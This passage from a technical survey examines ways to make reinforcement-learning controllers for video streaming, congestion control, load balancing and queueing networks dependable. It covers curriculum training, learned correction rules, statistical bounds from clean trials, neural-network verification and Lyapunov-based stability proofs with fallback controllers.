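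Genet first trains the policy for a few iterations on a broad mixture of conditions. It then searches for settings in which the policy falls furthest behind a hand-written rule. A setting consists of five or six parameters, such as the range of bandwidth and how often it changes. Bayesian optimisation chooses 15 settings to try, and Genet scores each by the policy's average shortfall over ten random examples. Genet then draws 30% of the training examples from the setting with the largest shortfall and 70% from the previous mixture, so each addition reduces the share of the earlier ones. The cycle stops after nine additions.

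Xia and colleagues tested policies on new examples from a wide range of conditions. Genet's policies outperformed those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 8% to 25% for video, 14% to 24% for congestion control and 15% for load balancing. Genet's policies also did better on recorded traces when trained only on artificial conditions.

When a policy falls far short of the best possible performance in some conditions, training on those conditions does not always help. Xia and colleagues give an example with two sets of bandwidth traces, one with small, frequent fluctuations and the other with large, infrequent ones. The policy had the larger shortfall on the first set, but adding that set to training barely helped and made performance on the second set worse. Adding the second set improved performance on both. A shortfall relative to a hand-written rule was a better guide, because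 the rule shows that a fairly simple strategy works there.

Curriculum training widens the range of conditions a policy can handle, but that range is still limited. On one of five real network paths, Genet's congestion controller did worse than the hand-written rules because the path had a deeper queue than any in training.

### Rules that correct single decisions

REGUARD leaves the policy's weights unchanged and corrects some of its actions as it runs. It learns when to correct them from the scenarios it has already found. In each scenario, it compares what the policy did with what the best reference did. It then labels the policy's states "back off" if the policy was too aggressive, "push harder" if it was too cautious, or "abstain" if the reference was not clearly better.

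A rule-learning program then searches for simple conditions that predict the labels. The thresholds in these conditions come from the policy's behaviour on normal traces, such as the 25th or 95th percentile of each observed quantity. One rule for the load balancer marks a decision as risky when the incoming job is small, slow server 1 has more work than the least-loaded server, fast server 9 would remain lightly loaded after taking the job, and the load across the servers is uneven. Other rules specify which servers the policy may use in that case.

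If no rule applies, the policy's action goes through unchanged. If one does, REGUARD raises or lowers Sage's sending decision by a fixed step. For Pensieve and the load balancer, it removes the unsafe options and picks the remaining one that the policy ranked highest. The policy therefore still makes most decisions, whereas some other designs hand control to a fallback controller. Checking the rules is quick. Sage's decisions took 41% of its 10-millisecond interval without REGUARD and 48% to 50% with it.

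In one round, on traces unseen by the rule learner, the rules removed 85% of the gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for the load balancer. They also reduced the small gap on ordinary traces by 19% to 36%. Hè and colleagues then searched for new failures of the protected policies, added them to the data, and relearned all the rules from scratch. The process resembles DAgger, which also gathers expert answers in the states that the current policy reaches.

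| Policy | Gap before any rules | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Park's load balancer | 33.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Pensieve (logarithm) | 4.84 | 1.93 | 1.22 | 1.24 |

Each figure is the average gap that a new search found against the policy at that stage of repair. The load balancer's gap was lower at the start of this experiment than in the earlier one. The trend is encouraging, but every figure is a lower bound. The search may find less after each repair because fewer failures remain, or because the remaining ones are harder for it to find. A different search, run by people who did not write the rules, would help to show which explanation is right.

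### Conditions that the search never reached

The best available test of the rules' coverage uses scenarios from other search methods. REGUARD's rules removed 90% of Sage's gap on scenarios from Gilad and colleagues' method and 99% on scenarios from Genet. They removed 75% of Pensieve's gap under random conditions and 68% of the load balancer's gap on scenarios from the 2019 method.

They helped much less on scenarios from Indago, a method that trains a second model to predict failures, removing 22% of Pensieve's gap and 36% of the load balancer's. Pensieve's gap on these scenarios was only slightly larger than on ordinary traces, so there was little room for improvement. Even so, the range from 22% to 99% shows that the 79–85% figure does not hold for every kind of scenario.

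All of these methods also varied much the same conditions. For the load balancer, REGUARD changed the arrival times and sizes of jobs but not the servers' speeds. The rules therefore encode a fixed set of fast servers. If a failing disk made server 9 slow, the rule described above would still steer small jobs towards it until its queue grew so long that one of the rule's conditions no longer held. The rules cannot detect a slow server any earlier because they use the same observations as the policy, which do not include server speeds.

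If no rule applies in an unfamiliar state, REGUARD makes no correction and the policy acts without protection. A rule that does apply may prescribe a correction that worked only in the scenarios it came from. For example, making Sage send more is right when the link has recovered and Sage has not, but wrong if the delivery rate is low for some other reason, such as a new bottleneck. The fixed step size limits the harm from any one correction, but the harm can accumulate if a rule keeps firing.

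An engineer can at least read the rules and look for such cases, which is harder with a retrained network. The rules cover recurring faults within the conditions that the search explored. There is no evidence that either the rules or a retrained policy would work outside those conditions.

### What failure-free trials can show

Random trials can provide what a search cannot, an upper limit on how often the policy fails. Suppose each trial independently draws its conditions from the same distribution, and the policy fails with probability p in each one. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence:

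(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. It is also why ruling out 0.15 extra outages a year required 20 outage-free years in the earlier calculation, since 3 ÷ 0.15 = 20.

If a policy passes all 600 recorded video traces, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/600, or 0.5%. This assumes that the traces are independent, so several recordings of the same bus route would count for less than the same number of independent traces. To establish a rate below one in a million, the policy needs three million trials without a failure. With three-minute videos, that would take about ten days at the speed of Pensieve's simulator. That much computing time is often practical for a simulated policy.

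Finding a test distribution that matches live use is harder. If no scenario is more than k times as likely in live use as in the test, the bound on the live failure rate after n clean trials is k × 3/n. With three million clean trials and k = 100, the bound is one in 10,000. But if live traffic includes a scenario that the test could never produce, no finite k exists, and the trials don't limit how often the policy could fail in that scenario.

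Scenarios from a search that finds no failure do not count towards n, because the search selects them instead of drawing them from that distribution. Traces that engineers used to learn rules or retrain the policy do not count either. Every repair resets n to zero.

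## Proving properties of the policy network

Trials and searches run a policy on a finite number of inputs, so neither can rule out a failure on an untested input. A neural-network verifier analyzes every input in a range at once. The user supplies a trained network, a range of inputs (such as those where the video buffer is nearly empty) and a forbidden output (such as choosing the highest video quality). The verifier then proves that no input in the range produces the forbidden output, finds one that does (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

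A frozen policy network is a fixed formula, however long, which makes it possible to prove properties of it. A proof about a single decision needs no test data and no estimate of how likely each input is.

### One unit and a two-input policy

The networks in this section alternate weighted sums with rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a number v and returns h = max(0, v), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Solvers handle weighted sums easily, but each ReLU adds a choice between two cases, "on" (h = v) and "off" (h = 0).

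A common encoding represents this choice with a variable z that must be 0 or 1. If v always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities describe the unit exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h ≤ u × z, h ≤ v − l × (1 − z)

If z is 1, the second and fourth inequalities leave only h = v. If z is 0, the first and third leave only h = 0. A mixed-integer solver, which handles variables that must be whole numbers as well as ones that need not be, can search for values that satisfy every unit's inequalities and also give the forbidden output. If no such values exist, the property holds.

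A made-up hedging policy is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs are w, the time a request has already waited, and q, the time a new request would spend in the queue, both in units of 50 milliseconds. It calculates

h₁ = max(0, w − 1)

h₂ = max(0, w + q − 3)

y = h₁ − h₂

and sends a second copy of the request if y is above zero. The operator wants it never to hedge when the queue takes 100 milliseconds or more. The range is therefore w from 0 to 4 and q from 2 to 5, and the forbidden output is y > 0.

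The check that needs the least computation works out the range of each unit separately. Over these inputs h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 6, so the check gives y an upper bound of 3 − 0 = 3, which proves nothing. But h₁ reaches 3 only when w is 4, and h₂ is then at least 3. The bound is too high, an over-approximation, because it combines values of h₁ and h₂ from two different inputs.

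An exact verifier goes through the on and off cases instead:

| h₁ | h₂ | Output y | Can the policy hedge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | no |
| off | on | 3 − w − q | no, because w + q is at least 3 when h₂ is on |
| on | off | none | this case cannot occur, because w > 1 and q ≥ 2 switch h₂ on |
| on | on | 2 − q | no, because q is at least 2 |

The property therefore holds for every input in the range. If the operator extends the range down to a queue of 75 milliseconds (q = 1.5), the last case allows y = 0.5, and the verifier can return the counterexample w = 3, q = 1.5.

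Two units give four cases, and each additional unit doubles the number. A standard-sized Pensieve network has 896 units. Solvers skip most of the cases by first finding the units that stay on or stay off over the whole input range. A wider range has fewer such units, which is one reason proofs get harder as the range grows.

### From single situations to whole ranges

whiRL, a tool from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, checks learned controllers in situations that the user describes. Its first version found that Aurora, a learned congestion controller, can reduce its sending rate when the network is in excellent condition. It also found that Pensieve can fail to raise the video quality when downloads are fast and the buffer is full. It could not settle whether Pensieve behaves properly in poor conditions.

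Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, settled that question for a narrow set of situations with a second version. They proved that Pensieve does not choose the highest quality when the buffer holds 4 seconds of video and the last eight downloads all took the same time. They checked download times from 4 to 15 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. The proof does not cover histories in which download times varied, such as a download of 5 seconds followed by one of 9.

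The first version found inputs on which the scheduler DeepRM tried to start a job although the cluster had no free resources. The second version proved, within seconds, that whenever the queue holds identical jobs, the network prefers starting the second job to waiting, whatever the cluster's resource usage. The earlier counterexamples were therefore typical of the policy, which had learned a bias towards one position in the queue.

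Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, argue that checks of single situations leave most of the input space uncovered. Someone also has to pick the situations and decide what the policy should do in each, and reinforcement learning has no list of correct answers to consult. Engineers do often know how a decision should change when an input changes, even if they cannot name the right decision. The researchers' tool, diffRL, therefore compares the policy at a state x with the same policy at a slightly different state x + s:

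f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d, for every x in X and every s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ

Here X is the range of states, lᵢ and uᵢ limit how far input i may move, f compares the two chosen actions, and d is the tolerance. The formula has two main uses:

- **Robustness:** every input may move by up to ε in either direction, and f is the absolute difference between the two actions. Small measurement errors should not cause a large change of action.
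- **Monotonicity:** only one input may move, in one direction, and f measures how far the action moves the wrong way. If faster downloads should never lower the video quality, f is π(x) − π(x + s). (The paper's general formula has this difference the other way round, but its experiments match the version here.)

Pensieve takes the action with the highest of its six outputs, and standard verifiers cannot easily handle a property in which any output might be the highest. diffRL therefore makes two linked copies of the network, one for x and one for x + s, and lists the pairs of actions that would break the property. For each pair (i, j), it uses the verifier to check whether output i can be the highest in the first copy while output j is the highest in the second. The property fails exactly when this is possible for at least one pair, so checking the pairs separately loses no precision.

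In the Pensieve experiments, a drop of three or more quality levels counted as a violation, which gives six forbidden pairs. Robustness also forbids upward jumps of that size, so it has twelve. This tolerance is generous, because each input could move by at most 0.01, and a policy that dropped two levels at every such step would pass. Its chosen bitrate could fall from 4,300 kilobits per second to 1,850 and then to 750 as measured throughput rose by 0.02.

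### What diffRL settled

Zangooei and colleagues limited each query to 600 seconds. They used up to three verifiers: a mixed-integer solver, a case-splitting tool called Marabou, and Alpha-Beta-CROWN, which calculates bounds and splits the range where they are too loose. Besides Pensieve and Aurora, they tested CMARS, which divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users and chooses from 15 or 30 allocation levels.

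| Controller | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Most queries over the middle 60% to 80% of each input's range | A few queries, even late in training | A growing share as the range approached 100%, especially for robustness |
| CMARS | Most queries for the 30-level networks | Some queries for each type of property, with many more in the three-layer, 15-level network | None for the two-layer networks, some for the three-layer ones, depending on the verifier |
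| Aurora | All three properties over 70% of each input's range | All three over the full range | None with the mixed-integer solver, but the other two verifiers timed out on the full range |

The percentages make the coverage look larger than it is. This version of Aurora has nine inputs, so a proof over 70% of each input's range covers only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the possible combinations. For Pensieve, trimming the ranges also removes the extremes. At the 60% setting, the proof leaves out the lowest fifth of the buffer range, where a bad choice is most likely to freeze the video.

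The Aurora refutations also need careful interpretation, because Aurora draws its action at random around an average that the network calculates. A violation means that this average moves from clearly "speed up" to clearly "slow down". The researchers report that the two drawn actions then point in opposite directions about 40% of the time, but their formula gives at least 48%. Even with no change in the inputs, random draws at the boundary they chose would produce the same reversal about 21% of the time. The researchers also used a retrained version of the original network, with comparable performance, after replacing a function that many verifiers do not support.

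The clearest failure was in CMARS. In a lightly loaded network, changing the inputs by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the allocation from 3 units to 29. An average over ordinary test traffic would be unlikely to reveal this jump. The jump wastes capacity, and it does more harm when another group needs the units.

The researchers trained two Pensieve policies, with 103,174 and 27,142 parameters, that earned almost the same reward throughout training. Verification left about 45% fewer queries undecided for the smaller one, so an operator who wants proofs has good reason to train the smallest network that performs well. In CMARS, the three-layer network with 15 levels violated the properties considerably more often than the two-layer one.

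The choice of verifier also mattered. For the larger Pensieve network, only one of the two applicable verifiers could settle about 60% of the queries that had an answer. Some queries that a verifier had proved safe became unsafe after further training.

### Proofs about several decisions in a row

A proof about a single decision does not cover the decisions that follow it. Proving a property of a sequence also requires a model of the environment that defines which inputs can follow which. In whiRL, Aurora's input holds the last ten observations, so two consecutive inputs must share nine of them, and only the newest observation in the second input can vary.

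The simplest method is bounded unrolling. The verifier chains k copies of the network, starts from a permitted initial state and searches for a violation within k steps. Finding none does not rule out a violation at step k + 1. Long chains also take a lot of computation to check, because each copy adds another full set of the network's units.

To prove something about runs of any length, whiRL 2.0 uses k-induction. Suppose G(x) is true when the policy does what the operator wants in state x, and T(x, x′) is true when x′ can follow x. The verifier looks for states x₁ to x_k such that

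T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) is true for every i < k, and G(xᵢ) is false for every i ≤ k

The sequence may start in any state. If no such sequence exists, the policy can never go k steps in a row without the desired behaviour, however long it has been running. If one exists but starts in a state that the real system never reaches, the result is inconclusive and the verifier tries a larger k.

Amir and colleagues proved two such properties for an Aurora network with a single layer of 48 units. The first is that Aurora must eventually raise its sending rate if conditions remain excellent. This proof needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. The second is that Aurora must eventually slow down if the link has a very small buffer and packets keep arriving at half the sending rate or less. This proof needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours. Under these conditions, Aurora can therefore make at most four decisions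 in a row without slowing down, although the proof does not establish how much it slows down on the fifth.

An invariant can make it unnecessary to check long chains. It divides all the states into two groups such that no single step leads from the first group to the second. If every starting state is in the first group and every bad state is in the second, the system can never reach a bad state. Finding a useful invariant is very hard in general, so the user of whiRL 2.0 specifies which inputs or outputs matter, and the tool then uses binary search to find the threshold at which the verifier's result changes.

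The researchers used one of these searches to look for the level of packet loss above which Aurora always slows down. They ran it on several copies of Aurora that had trained on the same data and earned similar rewards, and found that the copies had learned different rules. In some copies, failures to slow down depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent loss readings, and in others on the absolute size of those readings.

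### Choosing among trained copies

In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) use such differences between independently trained copies to choose a policy. They assume that good decisions in a given state resemble one another, while bad ones can be bad in many ways. On that assumption, copies that agree in unfamiliar conditions are more likely to be right.

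For two copies N₁ and N₂ and a range of inputs X, the disagreement is the largest gap between their outputs anywhere in the range:

D(N₁, N₂) = max over x in X of |N₁(x) − N₂(x)|

A verifier finds this maximum by repeatedly checking whether the gap can exceed a given value. Each copy's score is its average disagreement with the others. The method removes the quarter of the copies with the highest scores, recalculates the scores of the rest, and repeats until the remaining scores are similar.

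The researchers selected 16 copies of Aurora that all did well in training, where the initial sending rate was 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity. They then defined a range of new conditions, with small buffers and initial rates up to eight times the capacity. In simulation, only 7 of the 16 copies handled these conditions. The method kept three of those seven, including the best one, without using any rewards from the new conditions.

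The method also worked on two standard control problems. When the policy had to balance a pole on a cart, the method kept 3 of 16 copies, all from the 5 that coped with a longer track. When the policy had to drive a car out of a valley, the method kept 5 copies, all from the 12 that coped. Picking the same numbers of copies at random would have avoided every bad one in all three experiments about once in 5,000 attempts, so the hypothesis seems to have some truth to it, at least for these problems.

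The extended paper, *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024), added networks that had learned to add two numbers. The method again removed every bad copy, but this test was easier because the pool consisted of the five best and five worst networks. The Aurora experiments took 24,000 queries, 12 of which had not finished after 12 hours. A faster search without proofs often underestimated how much the copies disagreed and kept bad ones.

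The verifier proves how far the copies can disagree, but it remains a hypothesis that copies that agree also perform well. Copies trained in the same simulator can all learn from its mistakes. For example, if every copy of Park's load balancer learned to reserve a server for small jobs, checking for disagreement would not reveal the problem.

### Certificates during training

When a verifier shows that a policy violates a property, the designer can retrain the policy and check it again, but the new version may do no better. Canopy, the congestion controller that lost less of its link capacity than Orca in the adversarial tests, runs the verifier during training. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of Canopy, then called C3.

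Canopy starts from Orca, whose network takes the amount of data in flight that Cubic calculates and multiplies it by a factor between one quarter and four. The controller should not increase the data in flight when recent queueing delays are all high, or reduce it when they are all low. At every training step, the verifier checks each rule by computing an interval that contains every change the network could make for delays in the stated range. The rule is certified if every change in that interval obeys it.

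A yes-or-no answer would give the training algorithm little to learn from, because early networks almost always fail. Canopy instead scores the share of the interval that obeys the rule. If the possible changes run from −6 to +2 packets and the rule forbids an increase, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. Training then maximises

(1 − λ) × ordinary reward + λ × certificate score

with λ = 0.25 in the main experiments.

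The verifier uses the fast method from the hedging example, which treats each unit separately. To tighten the bounds, it cuts the range of delays into five slices and checks each one. In the hedging example, cutting the range of w into four slices lowers the upper bound on y from 3 to 1. Finer slices give tighter bounds but take longer to check.

In ordinary Orca training, the certificate score fell as the reward rose, so training for reward alone was moving the policy away from the two rules. When training also used the score, the controller fully satisfied a rule's certificate in 50% to 71% of decisions, 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's share. The other decisions were unproven but did not necessarily break the rule, because the bounds are still too wide.

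The 95th percentile of delay was 29% to 78% lower than Orca's on links with large buffers and 7% to 38% lower on links with small buffers. A second version, trained for robustness, lost at most 2% of its link use when the researchers added errors of up to 5% to the measured delay, while Orca lost up to 18%.

In exchange for these gains, Canopy used 7.5% less of the link than Orca on real mobile traces with large buffers. Raising λ to 0.75 cut delays by a further 42% and link use by a further 10.1%. Training also ran almost five times slower, at 6.2 rounds per second instead of 29.6.

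The verifier varies only the delay and keeps the other inputs, such as throughput and packet loss, at the values the controller has just observed, so the certificates do not cover every network condition. Yang and colleagues also do not verify sequences of decisions, which would require a model of the network.

### What a proof leaves open

The proof applies only within the range of inputs that a person chose. In the selection experiments, the bounds came from the designers' knowledge of the system or from simulations of the trained networks, so the bounds can have the same gaps as the simulator. The range for the small hedging policy ended at a queue of 250 milliseconds, but the backlog in the earlier worked example grew to about 50 times that limit.

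Zangooei and colleagues address the related objection that nobody can list all the histories that might lead to a decision. They reply that no list is needed, because a property that holds for every combination of inputs in the range also holds for every history that produces one of those combinations. The range includes some combinations that never occur in practice, such as fast measured throughput with download times that no available chunk could explain. Including them can cause false alarms but cannot hide a real violation. If the verifier returns an impossible counterexample, the user can exclude it and run the check again.

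The reply is sound for single decisions within the range, but it makes the proof harder because the verifier must also handle the impossible combinations. diffRL's queries timed out most often on full ranges. The proof also covers only what the policy observes. If a server slows down and the inputs do not show it, the policy's choice becomes a bad one even though the proof is still correct.

A proof about several decisions in a row depends on the model of the environment as well as the network. A model that includes next states the real system can't reach can only cause false alarms. But if the model leaves out something the real system can do, a proven property may fail in practice. The assumption about download speeds in Pensieve's simulator was an error of this second kind.

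A policy can make the whole system unstable even when each of its decisions looks sensible. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge that a network with a constant output passes all their checks. One such policy hedges every request. It is perfectly robust and never moves the wrong way, but it kept the backlog growing in the earlier worked example. The threshold autoscaler that collapsed under observation lag would also pass a monotonicity check, because it adds replicas when the measured load is high and removes them when it is low. To rule out such behaviour, a proof has to include the queue, the arrivals and the delay in the readings as well as the network.

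## Proving that queues stay bounded

If a fallback controller with enough spare capacity takes over whenever the backlog passes a threshold, the average backlog stays finite whatever the neural network does below that threshold. The proof comes from queueing theory, takes a few lines of algebra, and doesn't require analysing the network's weights.

### One queue and two controllers

Divide time into steps, and let Q(t) be the number of jobs waiting at step t. During the step A(t) jobs arrive and the servers can finish S(t), so

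Q(t+1) = max(Q(t) + A(t) − S(t), 0)

The learned policy acts while Q is at most U, and the fallback acts while Q is above U.

The proof follows a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from rest. Here it is V = Q²/2. If V falls on average whenever the queue is long, the queue cannot keep drifting upwards. Squaring the equation for Q(t+1) gives

V(t+1) − V(t) ≤ Q(t) × (A(t) − S(t)) + (A(t) − S(t))²/2

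It is an inequality because replacing a negative number with zero can only make the square smaller.

Suppose that above U the fallback can serve on average e more jobs per step than arrive. At or below U, the queue grows by at most a jobs per step on average, however badly the learned policy chooses. Let B be an upper limit on the average of (A − S)²/2 under either controller. The average change in V is then at most B − eQ above the threshold and at most B + aQ at or below it. Since Q cannot exceed U in the second case, a single inequality covers both:

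average change in V ≤ B + (a + e) × U − e × Q

Now add this up over T steps. The changes on the left collapse into the final V minus the initial V, and the final V cannot be negative. Dividing by e × T and letting T grow removes the initial value, which leaves

long-run mean of Q ≤ U + (B + a × U)/e

With U = 100, a = 2, B = 2 and e = 0.1, the bound is 100 + (2 + 200)/0.1 = 2,120 jobs.

This calculation doesn't use the network's weights. If the policy stopped serving jobs altogether, a would be the arrival rate. An operator can therefore retrain the network every night without redoing the proof, whereas a verifier has to check each new version.

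### How loose the bound is

The 2,120 figure is far above any average queue length these assumptions would produce, because the calculation treats every step as if the queue were at the threshold and still growing under the learned policy. In fact, the fallback takes over as soon as the queue passes the threshold.

Following only the part of the queue above the threshold, W = max(Q − U, 0), gives a much smaller number. In a step that starts at or below U, W starts at zero and cannot exceed that step's growth, so W²/2 rises by at most B on average. In a step that starts above U, the average change in W²/2 is at most B − eW. The expression B − eW therefore covers both cases, the long-run mean of W is at most B/e, and

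long-run mean of Q ≤ U + B/e = 100 + 20 = 120

The same assumptions support a bound about one eighteenth as large, and it no longer depends on the growth rate a. Such a bound shows that the average is finite, but its size can depend more on the chosen Lyapunov function than on the system.

Even the smaller bound limits only an average, not the longest queue. A mean excess of 20 jobs still allows the queue to be 2,000 jobs above the threshold 1% of the time, or more than three days a year. To rule out an outage or promise a service-level objective, operators also need a limit on these rare long queues.

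Everything depends on e being positive. Suppose the spare capacity of 0.1 comes from servers that finish 10 jobs per step while 9.9 arrive. If arrivals rise by 1%, e falls to 0.001. With the other figures unchanged, the tighter bound rises from 120 to 2,100 jobs and the looser one from 2,120 to 202,100. If arrivals rise by 2%, they exceed capacity, and no bound exists because the queue grows under any controller that accepts every job. (In the earlier hedging example, a fallback that never hedges would have had ample spare capacity.)

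### Learning the best policy below the threshold

The derivation holds however badly the network performs below U. *RL-QN* proves a stronger result for a learned policy that performs well there. The algorithm uses a hypothetical copy of the system in which each queue holds at most U jobs and drops the rest. It estimates how this copy responds to each action, then calculates the copy's best policy. Some training episodes use random actions to collect data, and these episodes become rarer over time. When backlogs grow beyond the learning region, the algorithm switches to a rule already known to stabilise the queues.

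According to the main theorem, the average backlog in late episodes exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

Uᵐ / exp(U)

where m depends on the fallback's Lyapunov function and on how quickly the system can move between backlogs. If m is 5, for example, the ratio is about 4.5 at U = 10 and 0.007 at U = 20. The theorem does not cover the average over the whole run, including the early exploration, for which the researchers only conjecture the same result.

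Raising U shrinks this gap but raises the bound from the simple derivation. The two results are consistent because the gap result assumes that the algorithm has found the best policy for the imagined copy, while the simple bound holds for any policy. A low threshold is therefore the safer choice for an operator who has little confidence in a learned policy.

The theorem needs four main assumptions:

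- A known policy shrinks a Lyapunov function on average whenever the longest queue exceeds some length.
- The best policy for the imagined copy also has a Lyapunov function that falls on average when queues are long.
- Some policy can move the copy from any backlog to any other in an average time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the distance between them.
- Small errors in the estimated probabilities do not change which policy is best.

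Standard rules satisfy the first assumption in many networks. The third is hard to verify, and the researchers checked it by simulating a two-queue system. They also assume that the system's behaviour does not change while the algorithm learns.

In simulations with one server and two queues, the average backlog fell from 2.38 jobs at a threshold of U = 5 to 2.24 at U = 10, and was still 2.24 at U = 20. At U = 8, the backlog was 23.1% lower than with the fallback alone, which always serves the longest queue, and the computation took 17% longer.

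With ten queues, the fallback averaged 7.6 jobs, while the learned policy averaged 7 at U = 5 and about 6 when U was above 10. However, ten queues with up to 10 jobs each have about 26 billion possible states, too many for the general method. The researchers instead relied on a known theorem that the best rule for this system is to serve the non-empty queue with the highest service rate. The algorithm only had to estimate ten rates, so the result provides little evidence about how well the general method scales.

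In a simulated network switch with four queues, the learned policy beat the fallback when the busiest port was at 80% of its capacity, but only matched it when every port was at 98%. The fallback is already close to optimal in heavy traffic, so learning can improve little on it when instability is most likely.

### Training on a live queue with interventions

Wigmore and colleagues apply the same division to a neural network that learns on the running system. They prove that the combined policy is stable if the region where the neural network acts is finite and the fallback satisfies a standard drift condition. The condition requires that, everywhere outside a finite region, the fallback reduces some Lyapunov function on average by at least 1 plus the total backlog. The proof covers networks of many queues and holds for any neural network.

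The interventions also affect training. The policy network learns directly only from steps in which it chose the action, but a second network, which estimates future backlog, learns from every step, including those in which the fallback acted. The policy can therefore learn to avoid an action because it leads to an intervention later.

To set the threshold, Wigmore and colleagues run the fallback alone and record how the Lyapunov function changes at each backlog. They look for the lowest backlog beyond which the function reliably falls. The estimates are noisy because the system rarely reaches long backlogs. For a wireless network with four users, the raw data gave a threshold of 44 packets and the smoothed data gave 22. Either threshold keeps the queue stable, but the higher one leaves the untrained neural network in control in more states, which slows learning.

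They tested the method on four simulated networks, with five runs on each. The fallback was MaxWeight on the two single-hop networks, where each packet crosses one link, and Backpressure on the two multi-hop networks. Backpressure sends packets from congested nodes towards less congested ones. The intervention-assisted policies had a lower average backlog than the fallback on all four networks. The better of the two training algorithms needed about 100,000 steps to overtake the fallback on the smaller network of each type and about 300,000 on the larger one. If each step took half a second, 300,000 steps would take nearly two days.

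Without interventions, PPO stabilised only the smallest network, which was also the only one that random actions could stabilise. An untrained policy acts almost at random, and on the other three networks the queues grew before the policy had learned enough to control them.

*Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks* (2026) uses the same safeguard, with Backpressure as the fallback. Its training algorithms need only the measured average cost, so they don't have to estimate the value of infinitely many states. The learned policies outperformed PPO and priority rules in the more complex networks. The stability guarantee holds only if the load is strictly within the stability region, the set of arrival rates that some policy can serve without queues growing forever.

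### Changing what the policy learns from

Pavse and colleagues do without a fallback and try to make the learned policy stable by itself. Their method, STOP, adds the change in a Lyapunov function ℓ to the cost of each step:

training cost = c(s′) + ℓ(s′) − ℓ(s)

Here, s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and c is the ordinary cost, such as total queue length. An action that lengthens the queues incurs an immediate penalty on top of c, and one that shortens them receives a reduction from c.

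The added terms do not change which policy is best in the long run. Each intermediate state's ℓ is added once and subtracted once, so the terms sum over T steps to the last value of ℓ minus the first. Under an optimal policy, this difference divided by T shrinks to zero as T grows, provided the average of ℓ stays finite. Under a policy whose queues keep growing, the difference can only add to the cost.

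STOP also compresses the network's inputs by replacing each queue length x with the natural logarithm of x + 1, which turns 10 into 2.4 and 10,000 into 9.2. Long queues then produce inputs closer to those from training, when queues were short.

In the simplest two-queue test, arriving work required 79% of the server's capacity. Plain PPO spent about 40% of its steps serving an empty queue, which left too little capacity for the arriving work. With the added penalty, the policy soon stopped serving empty queues. After 100,000 steps, the total backlog was at most 20 jobs with probability 0.95.

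Pavse and colleagues ran six main queueing experiments with 20 trials each. Plain PPO was unstable in all six. STOP beat MaxWeight or came close to it in four, even though MaxWeight was given the service rates and STOP was not. But the researchers tried seven versions of ℓ, from the sum of the queue lengths to the sum of their fifth powers, so STOP had several chances to do well in each setting. The sum of cubes worked reasonably well in every setting. Low powers may not have discouraged bad actions enough, and high powers made the training signal very noisy.

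In a two-queue network with unreliable connections, STOP did much worse without the compressed inputs, and compression without the added penalty did not stabilise the queues.

In one experiment with very high load, every method was unstable, including MaxWeight. The experiment appears to use a setting where, according to the listed rates, one type of job arrives at 0.8 per unit of time and the only server that can handle it completes 0.8. Unless a separate load factor reduces the arrivals, that server had no spare capacity, and no training signal could have stabilised the queue.

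Wigmore and colleagues report worse results for STOP. Their variant failed on three of their four networks and in two of five runs on the remaining one. They had changed the algorithm and tuned it only on the smallest network, so their results may not apply to the original. Still, the disagreement shows the weakness of relying on a training signal. The mathematics guarantees that the best policy remains the best, but not that training will find it, and the queue can grow very long before it does.

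### Stability without a known fallback

Shah, Xie and Xu (2020), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning with Unbounded State Space*, argue that offline training alone cannot guarantee stability. Training data covers only a finite number of backlogs, and a live queue has some chance of exceeding them all. In those states the policy has only default values to act on and may waste capacity on an empty queue. A fallback rule such as "serve the longest queue" avoids this problem because it specifies an action for every possible backlog.

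Shah and colleagues instead have the controller plan afresh at every step. It simulates several possible outcomes of each action, then several outcomes of each action that could follow, and so on to a fixed depth, and favours the actions with the best estimated results. They prove that this method is stable if the optimal policy has a Lyapunov function that falls by at least α per step on average when the backlog is long. The controller can run without being given this function.

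This method needs too many simulations to be practical for a busy system. Even in the more efficient version, which assumes that similar states have similar values, the number of simulations grows roughly as 1/α^(2d+4), where d is the number of queues. Halving α multiplies that number by at least 256 for two queues and by about 17 million for ten. α shrinks towards zero as the load approaches capacity, so the controller needs more computing time under heavy load, when less is available.

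Later work confirms that standard algorithms have trouble with unlimited queues. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run value in every state. *On the instability of local learning algorithms* (2025) points out that the classical proof that Q-learning converges assumes a finite number of states, and argues that Q-learning can fail when there are infinitely many.

*Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) derives a stability guarantee from a finite number of recorded runs, without a model of the system. The guarantee covers general control problems and holds with a calculated probability, not with certainty. An operator could use such a result when no stabilising rule is known, but the runs provide no evidence about workloads they don't include.

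A small group of researchers developed these approaches. Qiaomin Xie co-wrote the papers on RL-QN, STOP and planning at every step, and Eytan Modiano co-wrote those on RL-QN and interventions. Anyone can check the proofs, but researchers outside this group need to repeat the simulations, preferably on recorded production traffic.

### What a production system would have to satisfy

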